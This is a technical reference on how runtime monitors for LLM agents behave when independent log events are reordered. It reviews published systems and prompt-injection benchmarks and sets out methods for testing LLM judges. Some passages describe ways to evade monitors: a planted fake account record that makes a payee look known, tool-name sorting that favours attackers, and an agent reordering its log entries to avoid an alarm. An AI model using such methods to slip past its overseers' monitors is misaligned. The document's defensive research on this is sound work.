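Projective closure suits agents that work separately and whose samples share no reliable clock. It is too strict when the agents communicate, because projective equivalence also ignores the order that messages impose. If "A has handed over the file" and "B has received it" belong to separate parts of the snapshot, a log in which B receives the file before A hands it over counts as equivalent to the real one. The hand-over rule depends on that order, so its monitor should record hand-overs as events that involve both agents.

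## Which common rules for AI agents pass the test

Published monitors for AI agents use a few rule shapes. For each shape, the swap test gives a list of failing pairs, and the rule is closed exactly when the declaration makes none of those pairs independent. In the table below, a, b and c are different kinds of event, and the monitor gives its verdict at the end of a finite log. The classifications in this section are original to this reference.

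| Rule | Pairs that must be dependent | Reason or witness |
|---|---|---|
| At most, at least or exactly *k* a's | none | swaps preserve the number of a's |
| No a at all | none | the same, with a count of zero |
| Not both a and b | none | swaps preserve which events occur |
| Every b has an earlier a ("a must precede b") | a with b | accepts ab, rejects ba |
| Every a has a later b ("a must be followed by b") | a with b | accepts ab, rejects ba |
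| No b after a | a with b | accepts ba, rejects ab |
| a, then b, then c, with anything between | a with b, b with c | accepts abc, rejects bac and acb |
| b immediately after every a | a and b with each other and with every other kind | accepts cab and abc, rejects acb |
| a comes first | a with every other kind | accepts ac, rejects ca |
| At most *k* a's in any *w* consecutive events (1 ≤ *k* < *w*) | a with every other kind | for *k* = 1, *w* = 2: accepts aca, rejects aac |

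For the three rules about the order of a and b, the verdict depends only on the sequence of a's and b's in the log. A swap changes that sequence only if it exchanges an a with a b, so no other pair can fail the test.

A monitor for "a, then b, then c" tracks how much of the list has appeared so far. Swapping two events matters only if they are the next two items on the list, so only neighbouring items that differ need to be dependent. This is also true of longer lists. The hand-over rule forbids a sequence of this kind.

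The last three rules depend on exact positions in the log. Swapping a event named in the rule with any other event can therefore change the verdict, while a swap that involves no named events cannot, because it leaves the named events in place. For a rule that allows at most *k* a's in any *w* consecutive events, one example is a log with one a, then *w* − *k* c's, then *k* more a's. No window of *w* events contains more than *k* a's, but swapping the first a with the c after it puts *k* + 1 of them in the last *w* events.

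A rule about positions will rarely pass when there are several agents, because some other agent nearly always does something unrelated. The rule's author often doesn't need exact positions. For example, "Run the tests immediately after every parser edit" probably means that the tests must run before the next edit. That version is closed because it depends only on the order of edits and test runs, which are dependent.

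### Counters and clocks

Rules that count events can depend on order if they use the count to decide whether another event is allowed. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* describes ContrAgent, a monitor whose rules can compare the number of calls to a tool with a limit. A rule that only limits the number of calls is closed. But a rule that lets an agent send external email only while there have been at most two confidential reads accepts rrer, where the email comes after two reads, and rejects rrre, where it comes after three. This rule fails the test if r and e are independent.

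Limits per unit of time are less sensitive to log order than limits per number of log entries. Kekatos and colleagues wrote a rule that allows at most two actuations of a device within six hours. If every event keeps its own timestamp, the verdict doesn't change with unrelated entries between two actuations or with the order in which the logger wrote the events. The verdict then depends on the clocks, which is a problem if two agents' clocks disagree by enough to move an event into or out of the six-hour window.

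Kekatos and colleagues also generated 1,400 logs to test timed and untimed rules, then altered logs in ways such as reordering events, duplicating them or shifting their times. The monitor, MonPoly, gave the expected verdict in all 780 altered cases. This shows that MonPoly applies the rules as written, but not which reorderings a rule ought to ignore.

### What the published systems assume about order

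Five recent systems or studies apply such rules to agents. All of them read events as a single sequence.

| System or study | What the rules can refer to | Parallel calls and several agents |
|---|---|---|
| *AgentLTL* | tool names, arguments, results, positions, and values found in the log | leaves coordination between agents outside its scope and cannot express non-interference between parallel calls |
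| Agent-C | tools, arguments, outputs, and the tools' state just before a call | models one agent that makes one call at a time |
| MENTOR | calls and their results, with arguments such as a travel route | models one agent, alternating calls and responses |
| ContrAgent | true-or-false tests on calls, results, permissions and counters | gives each action one position; a rule can test whether one agent reads data another wrote |
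| MonPoly study | types of action, data such as a payee's name, and clock times | replays recorded calls in the order of the log |

None of the five states an independence relation. The work on MENTOR describes a procedural manual as inducing a partial order over tool calls, but this is the order the manual requires, and it doesn't show which calls could be swapped without changing the result. To classify a published rule, a tester therefore has to look at what the tools do and work out which calls are independent.

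*AgentLTL* notes that its logic cannot express hyperproperties, which are properties of several logs taken together. Trace closure is a hyperproperty because it requires the same verdict on different orderings of independent events. A rule evaluated on one log at a time therefore cannot require its own closure, so someone has to test for closure separately.

### Authentication before access

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which checks each tool call before it runs. Agent-C adds the proposed call to the log and uses a constraint solver to check whether the extended log satisfies the rules. If it doesn't, the model has to generate another call.

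One published rule requires a shop's customer-service agent to find the customer's account by email address before looking up an order, and that account must own the order. If a is a successful account search and b is an order lookup, the rule is "every b has an earlier a".

In Agent-C's execution model, the agent sees the result of each call before it chooses the next, so the two calls are dependent and the rule is closed. If a model instead issues both calls in one turn, using an email address and an order number that the customer supplied, the calls are independent, because both only read data and neither uses the other's output. The rule then accepts the log if the account search comes first and rejects it if the order lookup comes first, even though the agent made the same requests.

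Kamath and colleagues evaluated Agent-C on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated retail and airline customers. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, conformance to the rules rose from 77.4 to 100 per cent, and the share of tasks completed within the rules rose from 71.8 to 75.2 per cent. With GPT-5, conformance rose from 83.7 to 100 per cent, and the share of tasks completed within the rules rose from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent. Conformance reached 100 per cent largely because Agent-C is designed to refuse calls that break the rules it enforces. The increase in completed tasks is more informative, because blocking calls could easily have reduced it.

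### Known payees and missing approvals

A rule of the same shape can be closed even for parallel calls. One rule that Kekatos and colleagues tested lets an agent transfer money only to a payee who appears in earlier account data. A transfer adds an entry to the account's history, which an account lookup reads, so moving the transfer before the lookup could make an unknown payee appear in the result. The two calls are therefore dependent, and the rule is closed.

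Kekatos and colleagues applied this rule to recorded runs of GPT-4o on banking tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the data an agent reads. It flagged 70.0 per cent of successful attacks and 24.0 per cent of benign runs. A broader rule, which required approval for every financial action, flagged 79.2 per cent of successful attacks and 44.0 per cent of benign runs. The benign rates are imprecise because there were only 25 benign runs.

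The payee rule also relied on text that an attacker could write. Adding one line that looked like an account record made the payee appear known in 94 per cent of the runs the rule had flagged. When Kekatos and colleagues changed the rule to accept only answers to lookups the agent had made, this attack never worked, and the detection rate stayed the same. Checking for closure would not have revealed the weakness, because the planted line changes the log's content and not its order.

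The study's main results come from five general rules, each requiring approval before a type of risky action, such as deleting data or sending it outside. At least one of these rules fired on 71.8 per cent of 483 attack chains from STAC, a collection of attacks built from individually harmless calls. On AgentDojo, the rules flagged 70.1 per cent of 1,931 successful attacks and 29.3 per cent of 123 benign runs.

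These rules have the shape "every b has an earlier a", where a is an approval and b is a risky action. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contains an approval, so on those logs the rules amount to a ban on risky actions, which is closed under every declaration. The results therefore give no evidence about how the rules behave when an approval and an action can appear in either order.

Kekatos and colleagues examined 1,980 recorded runs from τ-bench and found that in 52.5 per cent of them, the user gave permission before the agent changed anything. Each time, the user was answering a proposal from the agent. The agent saw the permission before it acted, so the two events were dependent and an approval rule would be closed. The rule might not be closed if one agent received the permission and another acted without hearing about it.

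### Checking the distance before booking

Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, use language models to translate procedural manuals into temporal logic. The resulting monitor blocks calls that would break the procedure and suggests calls that would advance the task. Their example is a manual for business travel, which includes these requirements for each route:

- The agent must check the distance before it books a train or a flight.
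- If the check returns less than 500 km, the agent must not book a flight afterwards.
- The requested booking must eventually succeed.

The third requirement is only that an event occur, so it is closed under any declaration. Now suppose the model issues the check and the booking in one turn. The check reads a distance and the booking creates a reservation, so they are independent. The other two requirements then fail the test. The first accepts the check followed by the booking but rejects the reverse order. The second rejects a short-distance check followed by a flight booking but accepts the reverse order.

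Together, the two requirements rule out a short flight in either order. If the booking comes first, it breaks the first requirement, and if the check comes first, the booking breaks the second. But the manual as a whole isn't closed, because a long flight passes only if the check comes first in the log.

Anand and colleagues evaluated MENTOR on three benchmarks covering eight domains. They report that it outperformed other guarding methods and raised the compliance of small open-weight models above that of proprietary models without the monitor. During translation, one language model writes example logs and labels them as compliant or not, and a checker compares the labels with the formula's verdicts. Adding a reordered copy of each example would take little extra work and would help find rules that depend on order by accident.

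### Rules taken from one correct run

*AgentLTL* derives the rules for its benchmark from a single correct run of each task. One rule requires all the tool calls from that run to appear in the same order, with other calls allowed between them.

In one type of task, the agent gets a list of numbers, sends even numbers to one tool and odd numbers to another, and adds up the results. Suppose the list has one even and one odd number, and the model calls both tools in one turn. The calls are independent because the tools keep no state and neither call needs the other's output. The two calls are adjacent in the required sequence, so the rule accepts one order and rejects the other, even though the total is the same.

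The benchmark ran each of seven models 360 times in each setting. Rules about the full sequence had the lowest pass rate of any group for every model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 94.4 per cent of the tasks correctly but passed 15.3 per cent of the sequence checks. *AgentLTL* attributes many ordering failures to models that run sequential calls in parallel or skip retrieval. Running calls in parallel is a mistake when one needs the other's result, but otherwise it may be harmless. The compliance score doesn't separate these cases, so the low pass rates may partly reflect arbitrary ordering requirements.

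This also matters for training. When the score made up half the reward for a four-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 13.4 to 57.2 per cent. But the same reward could also train a model to avoid harmless parallel calls.

Rules about counts, required calls and forbidden calls give the same verdict however independent events are ordered. It is less clear whether another example in *AgentLTL*, G(search → F cite), does too. *AgentLTL* explains the formula as requiring a citation after every search, which fails the test if the two are independent. However, its printed algorithm evaluates basic conditions such as "search was called" over the whole log, not at the current position. The formula then only requires that a log with a search also contains a citation, which passes whichever events are declared independent. Running both orders through the code would show which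 version it implements.

### When equivalent orders lead to different interventions

Closure guarantees the same verdict on every ordering of a completed log. A monitor that blocks actions changes which actions enter the log, so closure doesn't guarantee that the monitor will have the same effect under every ordering.

The rule "not both a confidential read (r) and an external email (e)", with r and e independent, is closed. The monitor enforces it correctly in either order, but the order determines which action it allows. If the agents attempt re, the monitor allows the read and blocks the email, and if they attempt er, it does the reverse. In a customer-service system with the rule "not both a refund and a replacement", the customer would receive whichever one an agent requested first.

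Blocking also makes the two actions dependent in practice, because each disables the other. The original declaration describes the agents and tools without the monitor.

A further check identifies the closed safety rules for which this cannot happen. In every reachable state that is not a violation, if the monitor would allow each of two independent events a and b on its own, it must also allow them in succession. "Not both r and e" fails this check at the start, where the monitor allows either event but not both.

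If a closed safety rule passes, the same attempted actions survive in either order. There are three cases:

- **The monitor would allow either action.** By the check, both go through in either order, and closure ensures that the monitor ends in the same state.
- **The monitor would allow only a.** It blocks b if b comes first. It also blocks b after a, because otherwise the rule would accept ab while rejecting ba, and so would not be closed.
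- **The monitor would allow neither.** It blocks both in either order.

The hand-over rule passes. Once a read and then a hand-over have occurred, the monitor blocks every external email, whether it comes before or after any further reads. The budget rule, which allows at most two external emails, passes if all emails count as the same kind of event. It fails if two agents can send email independently and each agent's emails count as a separate kind of event. When one email remains in the budget, the monitor would allow either agent's email but not both, so which one goes out depends on their order.

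This guarantee assumes that the agents attempt the same actions whatever the monitor blocks, but real agents react to being blocked. MENTOR tells the agent what to do next, Agent-C makes the model choose another call, and one setting of *AgentLTL* lets a blocked call through if the model immediately repeats it unchanged. An early difference in what the monitor blocks can therefore lead to quite different runs.

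As with the hand-over rule, the first alarm can come at different times in equivalent orders. This matters more if the monitor stops every agent at the first violation. Suppose the rule forbids all external email. If the email is attempted before the read (er), the monitor stops the system before the read happens. If the read comes first (re), it has already happened when the system stops. The rule is closed and passes the additional check, since blocking only the email would leave the read in both orders. But stopping the whole system also prevents unrelated actions that come later.

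*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* proves that, when a contract's assumptions hold, checking a completed log for a breach of a safety rule gives the same result as checking it step by step. If the rule is also closed, a violation triggers an alarm at some point in every ordering.

In the AgentDojo runs that Kekatos and colleagues replayed, a rule fired before the final harmful call in 52.4 per cent of successful attacks, with a median lead of one call. If the call that triggers the alarm and the harmful call are independent, swapping them could remove the advance warning.

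## Testing a language-model monitor by reordering transcripts

The exact tests need a rule written as an automaton or a formula. Many monitors instead use a language model to judge from the log and a written policy whether the agents broke the policy. Such a monitor has no table of states to check, so a tester can only run it on different orderings of the same trace and compare the verdicts. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. The tester doesn't need to know the correct output, only to check that a harmless change to the input leaves the output the same. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) reports about 560,000 such tests on three language models, using 36 kinds of harmless change.

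Some evidence suggests that order affects these models. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) trained models to recall lists. A recurrent network that produces its output from left to right, as chat models do, recalled the beginning of a list almost perfectly. T5, whose encoder reads the whole list in both directions, did not recall the beginning better than the rest.

### Preparing the transcripts

The tester starts with real logs, including borderline cases, because their verdicts change most easily. For each log, the tester builds the partial order from the declared independence relation and generates other orderings of the events that are consistent with it.

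Some logs don't contain enough information to identify which events can be reordered. *AgentTune* (2026), a framework for training tool-using agents, records three parallel calls as three ordered events, and when several agents share a log, it has no field for the agent responsible for each event. The tester would have to find out from another source which calls ran in parallel and which agent was responsible for each event. SymTrace, the replay tool in *Repair or Resample?* (2026), keeps a graph of which events depend on which, along with the order in which they occurred.

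The tester then removes whatever reveals the original order, such as timestamps, entry numbers and call identifiers that count upwards. Otherwise the judge could use these details to reconstruct that order, or treat their conflict with the new order as a sign of tampering. Dates can also sway a judge directly. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), GPT-4o compared pairs of answers, one labelled as written in 2025 and the other in 1950. On one set of factual questions, swapping the labels shifted its verdicts by 30 per cent towards the answer with the newer date.

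The original log needs the same treatment, or a difference in format will look like an effect of order. If the deployed monitor relies on timestamps, the tester can give each version new ones that match its order.

Reordering can also make free text false, which is harder to notice. If agent A writes "B has already emailed the client", moving B's email after that message makes the message false. The message also shows that A knew about the email, so the two events were wrongly declared independent. *From Untestable to Testable* warns that a change meant to be harmless may alter the meaning, so someone should read a sample of the reordered transcripts before trusting the results.

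### Separating the effect of order from chance

Each version of the transcript should go to the judge in a new conversation. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) cites an experiment by Temkit in which the tone of earlier turns shifted later judgments of the same item across 12 models. The judge should also answer in a fixed format. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026), about 24 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's free-text verdicts could not be extracted automatically.

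A language-model judge can give different verdicts even on identical transcripts. Ayyagari ran four judges ten times on the same comparisons of chatbot answers, with a fixed model version and the temperature at zero, a setting that should remove randomness. Between 0.13 and 9.7 per cent of verdicts flipped, depending on the judge and benchmark. For the main judge, the rate was about 40 per cent on items where its verdict changed at least once. A judge of agent runs in *trajectory-judge* (2026) was more consistent, giving different verdicts on 1 of 200 pairs of identical prompts.

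The test therefore needs a control in which the judge sees the same ordering several times. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs. The tester should mix these repeats with the reordered versions, so that a change in the service during the day affects both equally. Both should also have the same number of judgments, because a log judged in eleven orderings has many more chances to produce a disagreement than a log judged twice in one ordering.

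Counting disagreements can still miss a real effect of ordering. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (Bounite and Iklassov, 2026) gives an example that also applies to monitors. If a judge raises an alarm with probability 0.5 on one ordering and 0.6 on another, one verdict on each will differ half the time, but so will two verdicts on the first ordering. For a judge whose verdicts vary randomly, closure has to mean that every ordering of a trace has the same probability of each verdict. Testing this requires many judgments of each ordering, about 390 for an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing 0.5 from 0.6 at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

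To compare two orderings, the tester can calculate the share of verdicts that are alarms under each, then shuffle the verdicts between the orderings many times. If shuffling rarely produces a difference as large as the observed one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

The tester should compare verdicts log by log, because totals can hide changes that cancel out. Bounite and Iklassov examined Agent Security Bench, which scores whether hidden instructions trick an agent into calling an attacker's tool. An arbitrary setting in the test software affected the order in which the agent saw its tools. Changing it altered up to 17 per cent of the verdicts on one agent but moved the overall attack success rate by at most 5 percentage points.

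Scores can reveal order effects that are too small to change the verdict. If reordering raises the estimated probability of a violation from 0.10 to 0.45, a monitor with a threshold of 0.50 gives the same verdict, but reordering another log may move its score across the threshold. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) obtains such scores from the probabilities the model assigns to the possible verdict words.

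### Sampling the orderings

Judging every ordering is feasible only for short logs. If three agents each produce ten events, and only events from different agents are independent, there are more than five trillion orderings. Even counting the orderings of a partial order exactly is #P-complete, so no fast general method is known, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

The simplest way to sample is to build an ordering from left to right, choosing at random among the events whose predecessors have all appeared. This makes some orderings more likely than others. In the trace of hrreh, the sampler first places h, then chooses between r and e. Half of the time it picks e, which leaves herrh as the only possible ordering. The other two orderings, hrerh and hrreh, each come up a quarter of the time.

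Another method starts from the recorded log and repeatedly picks a random pair of neighbouring events. If the two events are independent, it swaps them with probability one half. After enough steps, every ordering is almost equally likely. *Generating uniform linear extensions using few random bits* (Huber, 2025) makes the result exactly uniform by running a second process that detects when the starting order no longer affects the result. For *n* events, this takes at most 2.75 *n*³ ln *n* simple operations on average, or about 13 million for a log of 100 events, which is far less computation than asking a language model for a verdict.

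Uniform sampling is right for estimating how often a random reordering changes the verdict, but it rarely produces extreme orderings. With ten reads and ten emails, it puts all the reads first once in every 184,756 draws on average, compared with once in every 1,024 for the left-to-right sampler. If two agents, A and B, each have a fixed order for their own events, a tester can also construct two extreme orderings directly, one with A's events as early as possible and the other with B's. Every pair of events that can occur in either order appears one way in the first ordering and the other way in the second, so these two orderings are a sensible place to begin.

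When real logs are scarce, a tester might describe the possible logs with an automaton and generate examples from it. Drawing logs uniformly at random would favour traces with many orderings. Among logs of twenty events, for example, the trace with ten reads and ten emails would come up 184,756 times as often as the one with twenty reads. *Counting and Sampling Traces in Regular Languages* (de Colnet, Meel and Mathur, 2026) gives an algorithm that draws traces almost uniformly instead. A related algorithm estimates how many traces of a given length the automaton allows, which is #P-hard to compute exactly even for a deterministic automaton. For a fixed independence relation, both algorithms run in polynomial time, but the exponent grows with the size of the largest set of mutually independent event types.

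These algorithms choose among traces, so the tester still needs a method such as Huber's to choose orderings within each trace. Someone also has to turn the sampled letters into realistic transcripts before a language model can judge them.

### Single swaps and distant orderings

A tester can compare the recorded log with versions that differ by one adjacent swap, or with orderings that may differ by many. If one swap changes the verdict, and does so again when the test is repeated, the tester knows which two entries are responsible. For an automaton, such a pair identifies two kinds of event whose order affects the verdict. A language model's verdict also depends on the entries' wording and position, so swapping the same two kinds of event may change it in one log but not in another.

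Testing single swaps can miss effects that build up over many swaps. Moving ten emails from after ten reads to before them takes 100 swaps, because each swap reverses one of the 10 × 10 read-email pairs. If each swap has a 1 per cent chance of flipping the verdict, the chance that the first and last orderings get different verdicts is at most 100 × 1 per cent, which is no useful limit. If the flips are independent, the two verdicts differ about 43 per cent of the time. To guarantee that they differ at most 1 per cent of the time, the chance of a flip would have to be at most 0.01 per cent per swap. Showing that with 95 per cent confidence takes about 30,000 swaps without a flip.

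The same arithmetic applies to scores. If each swap raises the score by half a point on a 100-point scale, no single swap looks important, but 100 swaps raise it by 50 points.

If a judge without random variation gives two orderings different verdicts, the one-swap lemma guarantees that at least one swap on the path between them changes the verdict. Testing swaps at random is unlikely to find it. It is better to start with two distant orderings that get different verdicts, judge the ordering halfway between them, and repeat with whichever half has different verdicts at its ends. For a path of 100 swaps, this finds a swap that changes the verdict in at most seven steps. If the judge varies at random, each step needs several judgments.

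### What a test without flips shows

Suppose a tester draws 300 logs at random, compares each with one random reordering, and finds no flips. If the true flip rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is 0.99 per cent, so the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the flip rate is below about 1 per cent. For *n* trials without a flip, this upper bound is approximately 3/*n*. One flip in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6 per cent.

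The trials have to be independent. Ten reorderings of each of 30 logs also make 300 comparisons, but reorderings of the same log tend to behave alike. In the worst case, either all ten reorderings of a log change the verdict or none do. The test then has only 30 independent trials, and the bound is 9.5 per cent.

A judge with random variation will usually produce some flips in a test. If it disagrees with itself on 3 per cent of identical repeats, about nine of the 300 comparisons will differ even if order has no effect. The tester then has to estimate the difference between the disagreement rates for reordered and repeated pairs. With nine disagreements among 300 pairs of each kind, the estimated difference is zero, but the 95 per cent interval extends about 2.7 percentage points either way.

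Sampling can show that a monitor is not trace-closed, because one confirmed witness is enough, but it can't show that a monitor is closed. An automaton's number of states limits how long a witness needs to be, but nobody knows a comparable limit for a language model that would make an exhaustive search feasible. Even a flip rate just under 1 per cent would mean that about 1,800 orderings of ten reads and ten emails get a different verdict. An agent that can influence the order of its log entries may look for those orderings, and a rate measured on random orderings doesn't limit how often it succeeds. The result also applies only to the model version and prompt tested.

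The policy in the prompt may itself cause a flip. For example, a judge that applies the log-order rule correctly must give re and er different verdicts. Where possible, the tester should write the policy as a formula and apply the exact test first. If the policy is closed, as the hand-over rule is, a consistent flip is the model's error.

### What experiments have found so far

No one appears to have published an experiment measuring how a judge's verdicts change when concurrent events in agents' logs are reordered. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) offers a test suite that alters agent runs in nine ways to test their judges, such as by introducing wrong arguments or removing steps, but none of these alterations reorders the steps.

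The nearest evidence on judges comes from Bounite and Iklassov, who took 98 proposed tool calls from conversations in τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Each judge received the policy, the conversation and the proposed call as fields of one structured record, and had to allow the call, block it or refer it to the user. The experiment changed only the order of the fields.

| Judge | Orders compared | More than one decision across orders | More than one decision across identical repeats | Standard order disagrees with most random orders |
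|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 7 | 7 of 98 | 1 of 98 | 2 of 98 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 11 | 17 of 98 | 0 of 98 | 3 of 97 |
| K2-Horizon-375B | 9 | 25 of 98 | 4 of 97 | 6 of 96 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11 | 64 of 98 | 0 of 98 | 18 of 92 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 11 | 87 of 98 | 2 of 98 | 14 of 86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 88 of 98 | 0 of 98 | 23 of 90 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 11 | 89 of 98 | 0 of 98 | 42 of 88 |

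Comparing pairs of judgments is fairer because it doesn't depend on the number of orders. Leaving out Gemini, which Bounite and Iklassov added later, each judge's verdicts differed in 7 to 47 per cent of pairs with random orders and in at most 2.8 per cent of pairs with the same order, so chance explains little of the effect. For the three most stable judges, every split was between allowing and blocking the call. Of the calls that each of the six judges did not allow in the standard order, it allowed at least 71 per cent in some other order, which could be exploited by whoever assembles the request.

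These results make it likely that the order of log entries matters too, but they don't show by how much. Moving a policy from before a long conversation to after it is a much larger change than swapping two neighbouring entries, and the turns of the conversation stayed in order throughout.

Other experiments reorder evidence or arguments. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), models decided legal disputes after reading arguments from both sides. Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the winner in 11 to 58 per cent of trials, depending on which model was judging. According to the study, some of this came from a consistent preference for one position in the order and some from general instability.

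*Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) gave models the same medical evidence in up to four new orders, shuffling first within clinical stages and then more widely if necessary. Between 29.0 and 52.9 per cent of final outcomes changed. The models were making diagnoses and could stop early, so this is weaker evidence about models acting as judges. The study also shows why a tester should compare both scores and verdicts. For all but one model, the probabilities assigned to the candidate diagnoses were on average very similar after reordering, yet 6.2 to 20.6 per cent of the final outcomes differed.

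Order does not always matter. When Ayyagari's judges compared answers from a strong and a weak model, the overall winner was the same whichever answer came first, and one judge's rate of random flips was 2.86 per cent in one order and 2.89 per cent in the other. A monitor's verdict on a clear violation in a log may likewise stay the same when events are reordered.

*ReplayLens* (2026) reordered an event log to study agents' memories rather than monitors. It restored the same events to four kinds of memory in a different order of arrival. Three still produced the same text for the agent to read. The fourth drops its oldest entries when full, so the order of arrival determined which events it kept. A monitor that reads only the end of a long log has the same weakness, even if its model handles reordering well.

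### Choosing an order for the judge

One remedy is to sort every log into a canonical ordering before the judge reads it. De Colnet and colleagues use the lexicographic normal form, which is the alphabetically first ordering of a trace. A program can produce it by repeatedly taking the alphabetically first event among those whose predecessors have all been taken. All three orderings of the trace of hrreh then become herrh. If the judge is deterministic, equivalent logs always get the same verdict.

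The verdict may still depend on the sorting rule. Sorting e before r gives herrh, which the log-order rule accepts, and this hides the read that came before the email in two of the three orderings. Sorting r before e gives hrreh, which the rule rejects. Agent Security Bench shows how a sorting rule that looks neutral can favour the attacker. Its attacker tools have names that begin with a capital letter, and its ordinary tools do not, so the usual computer sorting puts the attacker's tool first. Attacks on an agent based on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded in 48.2 per cent of cases with sorted tools, 29.5 per cent with the reverse order, and 38.1 per cent on average over twelve random arrangements.

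The last column of the table measures the same problem for judges. A test that compares only logs in canonical order would never detect it, so the tester should also run the judge on unsorted orderings. Sorting also complicates live monitoring. If e arrives after r, the canonical log changes from r to er, so the judge has to read it again from the start.

Another remedy is to judge several orderings and combine the verdicts. Bounite and Iklassov drew two separate sets of orders for each proposed call and checked whether the two sets led to contradictory decisions. With one order in each set, the decisions contradicted each other for 3 to 47 per cent of calls. Using three orders per set and requiring all three verdicts to agree cut this to between 0 and 2 per cent, but the judges then often abstained. The three most stable judges abstained on 5 to 11 per cent of calls and the other four on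 38 to 65 per cent. For the three stable judges, accepting the majority verdict across three orders reduced abstentions to at most 1 per cent, with contradictions on 2 to 5 per cent. The data don't include the correct verdicts, so these figures measure only consistency.

The choice of orders should depend only on the content of the log and a secret key. Otherwise someone could resubmit a request until it got favourable orders. Bounite and Iklassov use such keys for collections with no internal order. For a log, the key could decide which of the available events comes next.

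Averaging verdicts across orderings works well when a judge's errors vary with position. It works less well when the policy itself depends on order, because the combined verdict then reflects how many orderings break the policy. Under the log-order rule, a majority vote rejects the trace of hrreh by two to one, while the orderings er and re produce a tie. An operator who wants an alarm whenever any possible ordering breaks the rule needs an exact verdict over all orderings.

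The prompt can also give the judge the partial order itself. *DCFA* (2026), a method for finding which step caused a multi-agent system to fail, gives the model a causal graph along with the events. A simple version for a monitor is a separate record of each agent's events, which stays the same whichever ordering the logger wrote. If agents affect each other through shared files, the prompt has to list those dependencies too, because the judge can't tell from the Coder's and Tester's separate records whether the tests ran before or after the parser edit.

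The judge reads this structure as text, with one agent's record first and the dependencies in some order, so the tester should shuffle the records and dependencies too. The structure should also supplement the log, not replace it. In *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*, Singh (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 extract evidence from pairs of answers, then choose between the answers using only the extracted record. Their agreement with human preferences was 4 to 6 percentage points lower than when they did both in one step with the answers in view, and their verdicts were 8 to 10 points more likely to depend on the order of the answers.

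## When a rule fails: finding the cause, and recording or enforcing the order

A failed closure test produces a failing pair of events and a witness containing two logs. The declaration may be wrong, the rule may be wrong, or both may be right and the order may matter. To find out which, the operator first checks whether the two events commute, then asks the rule's author whether the two logs should get different verdicts.

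### Three causes and their remedies

*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Systems* (Khan, 2026) studies an agent that sets up a service with five tools, which create a database, run migrations that build its tables, load reference data, build a search index and switch on live traffic. Suppose someone declares the five calls independent because they go to different tools. The rule "nothing may use the database before it exists" then fails the check, with "create, migrate" (allowed) and "migrate, create" (forbidden) as a witness. A sandbox trial shows that the migration fails when it runs first, so the two calls don't commute. The remedy is to correct the declaration and keep the rule.

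The log-order rule, which forbids external email after a confidential read, fails for a different reason. A's read and B's email do commute. An operator shown the logs er and re will probably say that both are fine, because without a hand-over B could not have put anything from the file into the email. The operator meant to restrict influence but wrote a rule about order, so the remedy is to restate the rule in terms of what could have influenced the email, as the hand-over rule does.

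In other cases the order matters. Suppose an administrator revokes a credential that an agent has been using, and the rule is "no use of a credential after its revocation". The administrator and the agent never communicate. The logs "use, revoke" and "revoke, use" form a witness, and the operator wants different verdicts for them. A rule about influence would permit any use by someone who hadn't heard of the revocation, including a thief. The operator can fix this by recording the real order or enforcing one.

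Whether revoking a credential commutes with using it depends on the service. If the service looks up the credential at every use, a revocation makes later uses fail, so the two events were dependent all along and the service can record their order. If the service accepts a signed token until it expires, without checking for revocation, the use succeeds in either order and nothing in the system orders the two events.

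Enforcing an order does not fix a rule that should have been about influence. Even with a perfectly accurate log, the log-order rule would flag B for an email that had nothing to do with A's read.

### Declaring the failing pairs dependent

Peled and colleagues propose making failing pairs dependent until the rule is closed, which doesn't require finding the cause of the failure. They designed this repair for model checking, where its only drawback is a larger search.

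Suppose A makes ten reads and B sends ten emails, in any order, and the system's state records only how many of each have happened. If r and e are independent, a model checker can follow a single ordering, which passes through 21 states. If they are dependent, it has to cover all 184,756 orderings, which together pass through 121 states. The larger search gives the right answer for the log-order rule because the model checker generates both orders of every pair itself, so it doesn't need a record of which order occurred.

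A monitor needs the actual order of r and e. Declaring them dependent puts er and re in separate traces, so the log-order rule becomes closed. But this doesn't make the log more accurate, and it may still show er when the read came first.

For a monitor, the repair is therefore sound only if the log lists any two events of the newly dependent kinds in the order they took effect. The system already orders many other dependent pairs, as when an agent waits for one result before making the next call. But when two events are dependent only because a rule needs their order, the system might not order them. The operator then has to measure the order or impose it.

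The list of failing pairs shows how much work this involves. The revocation rule needs the order of only one pair. With forty kinds of event, the rule "a comes first" needs the order of a relative to each of the other 39, so rewriting the rule is probably less work. The extra dependent pairs don't break other rules that are already closed.

### Sequencers and locks

One way to impose an order is to send both kinds of event through a sequencer, a program that carries out one action at a time and logs it before starting the next. A lock achieves the same without a central program. Only one agent can hold the lock at a time, and an agent must hold it while it acts and logs the action. Both methods let either action come first, and the log shows which one did.

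Enforcing an order by running tool calls in sequence can take longer than running them in parallel. *Tool Executors*, part of the documentation for the agent-building toolkit Strands Agents, explains that the total time for parallel calls depends on the slowest call, not on the sum. Calls of 2, 3 and 10 seconds would therefore take about 10 seconds in parallel and 15 in sequence. The toolkit offers a sequential executor for cases where a later tool depends on a side effect of an earlier one.

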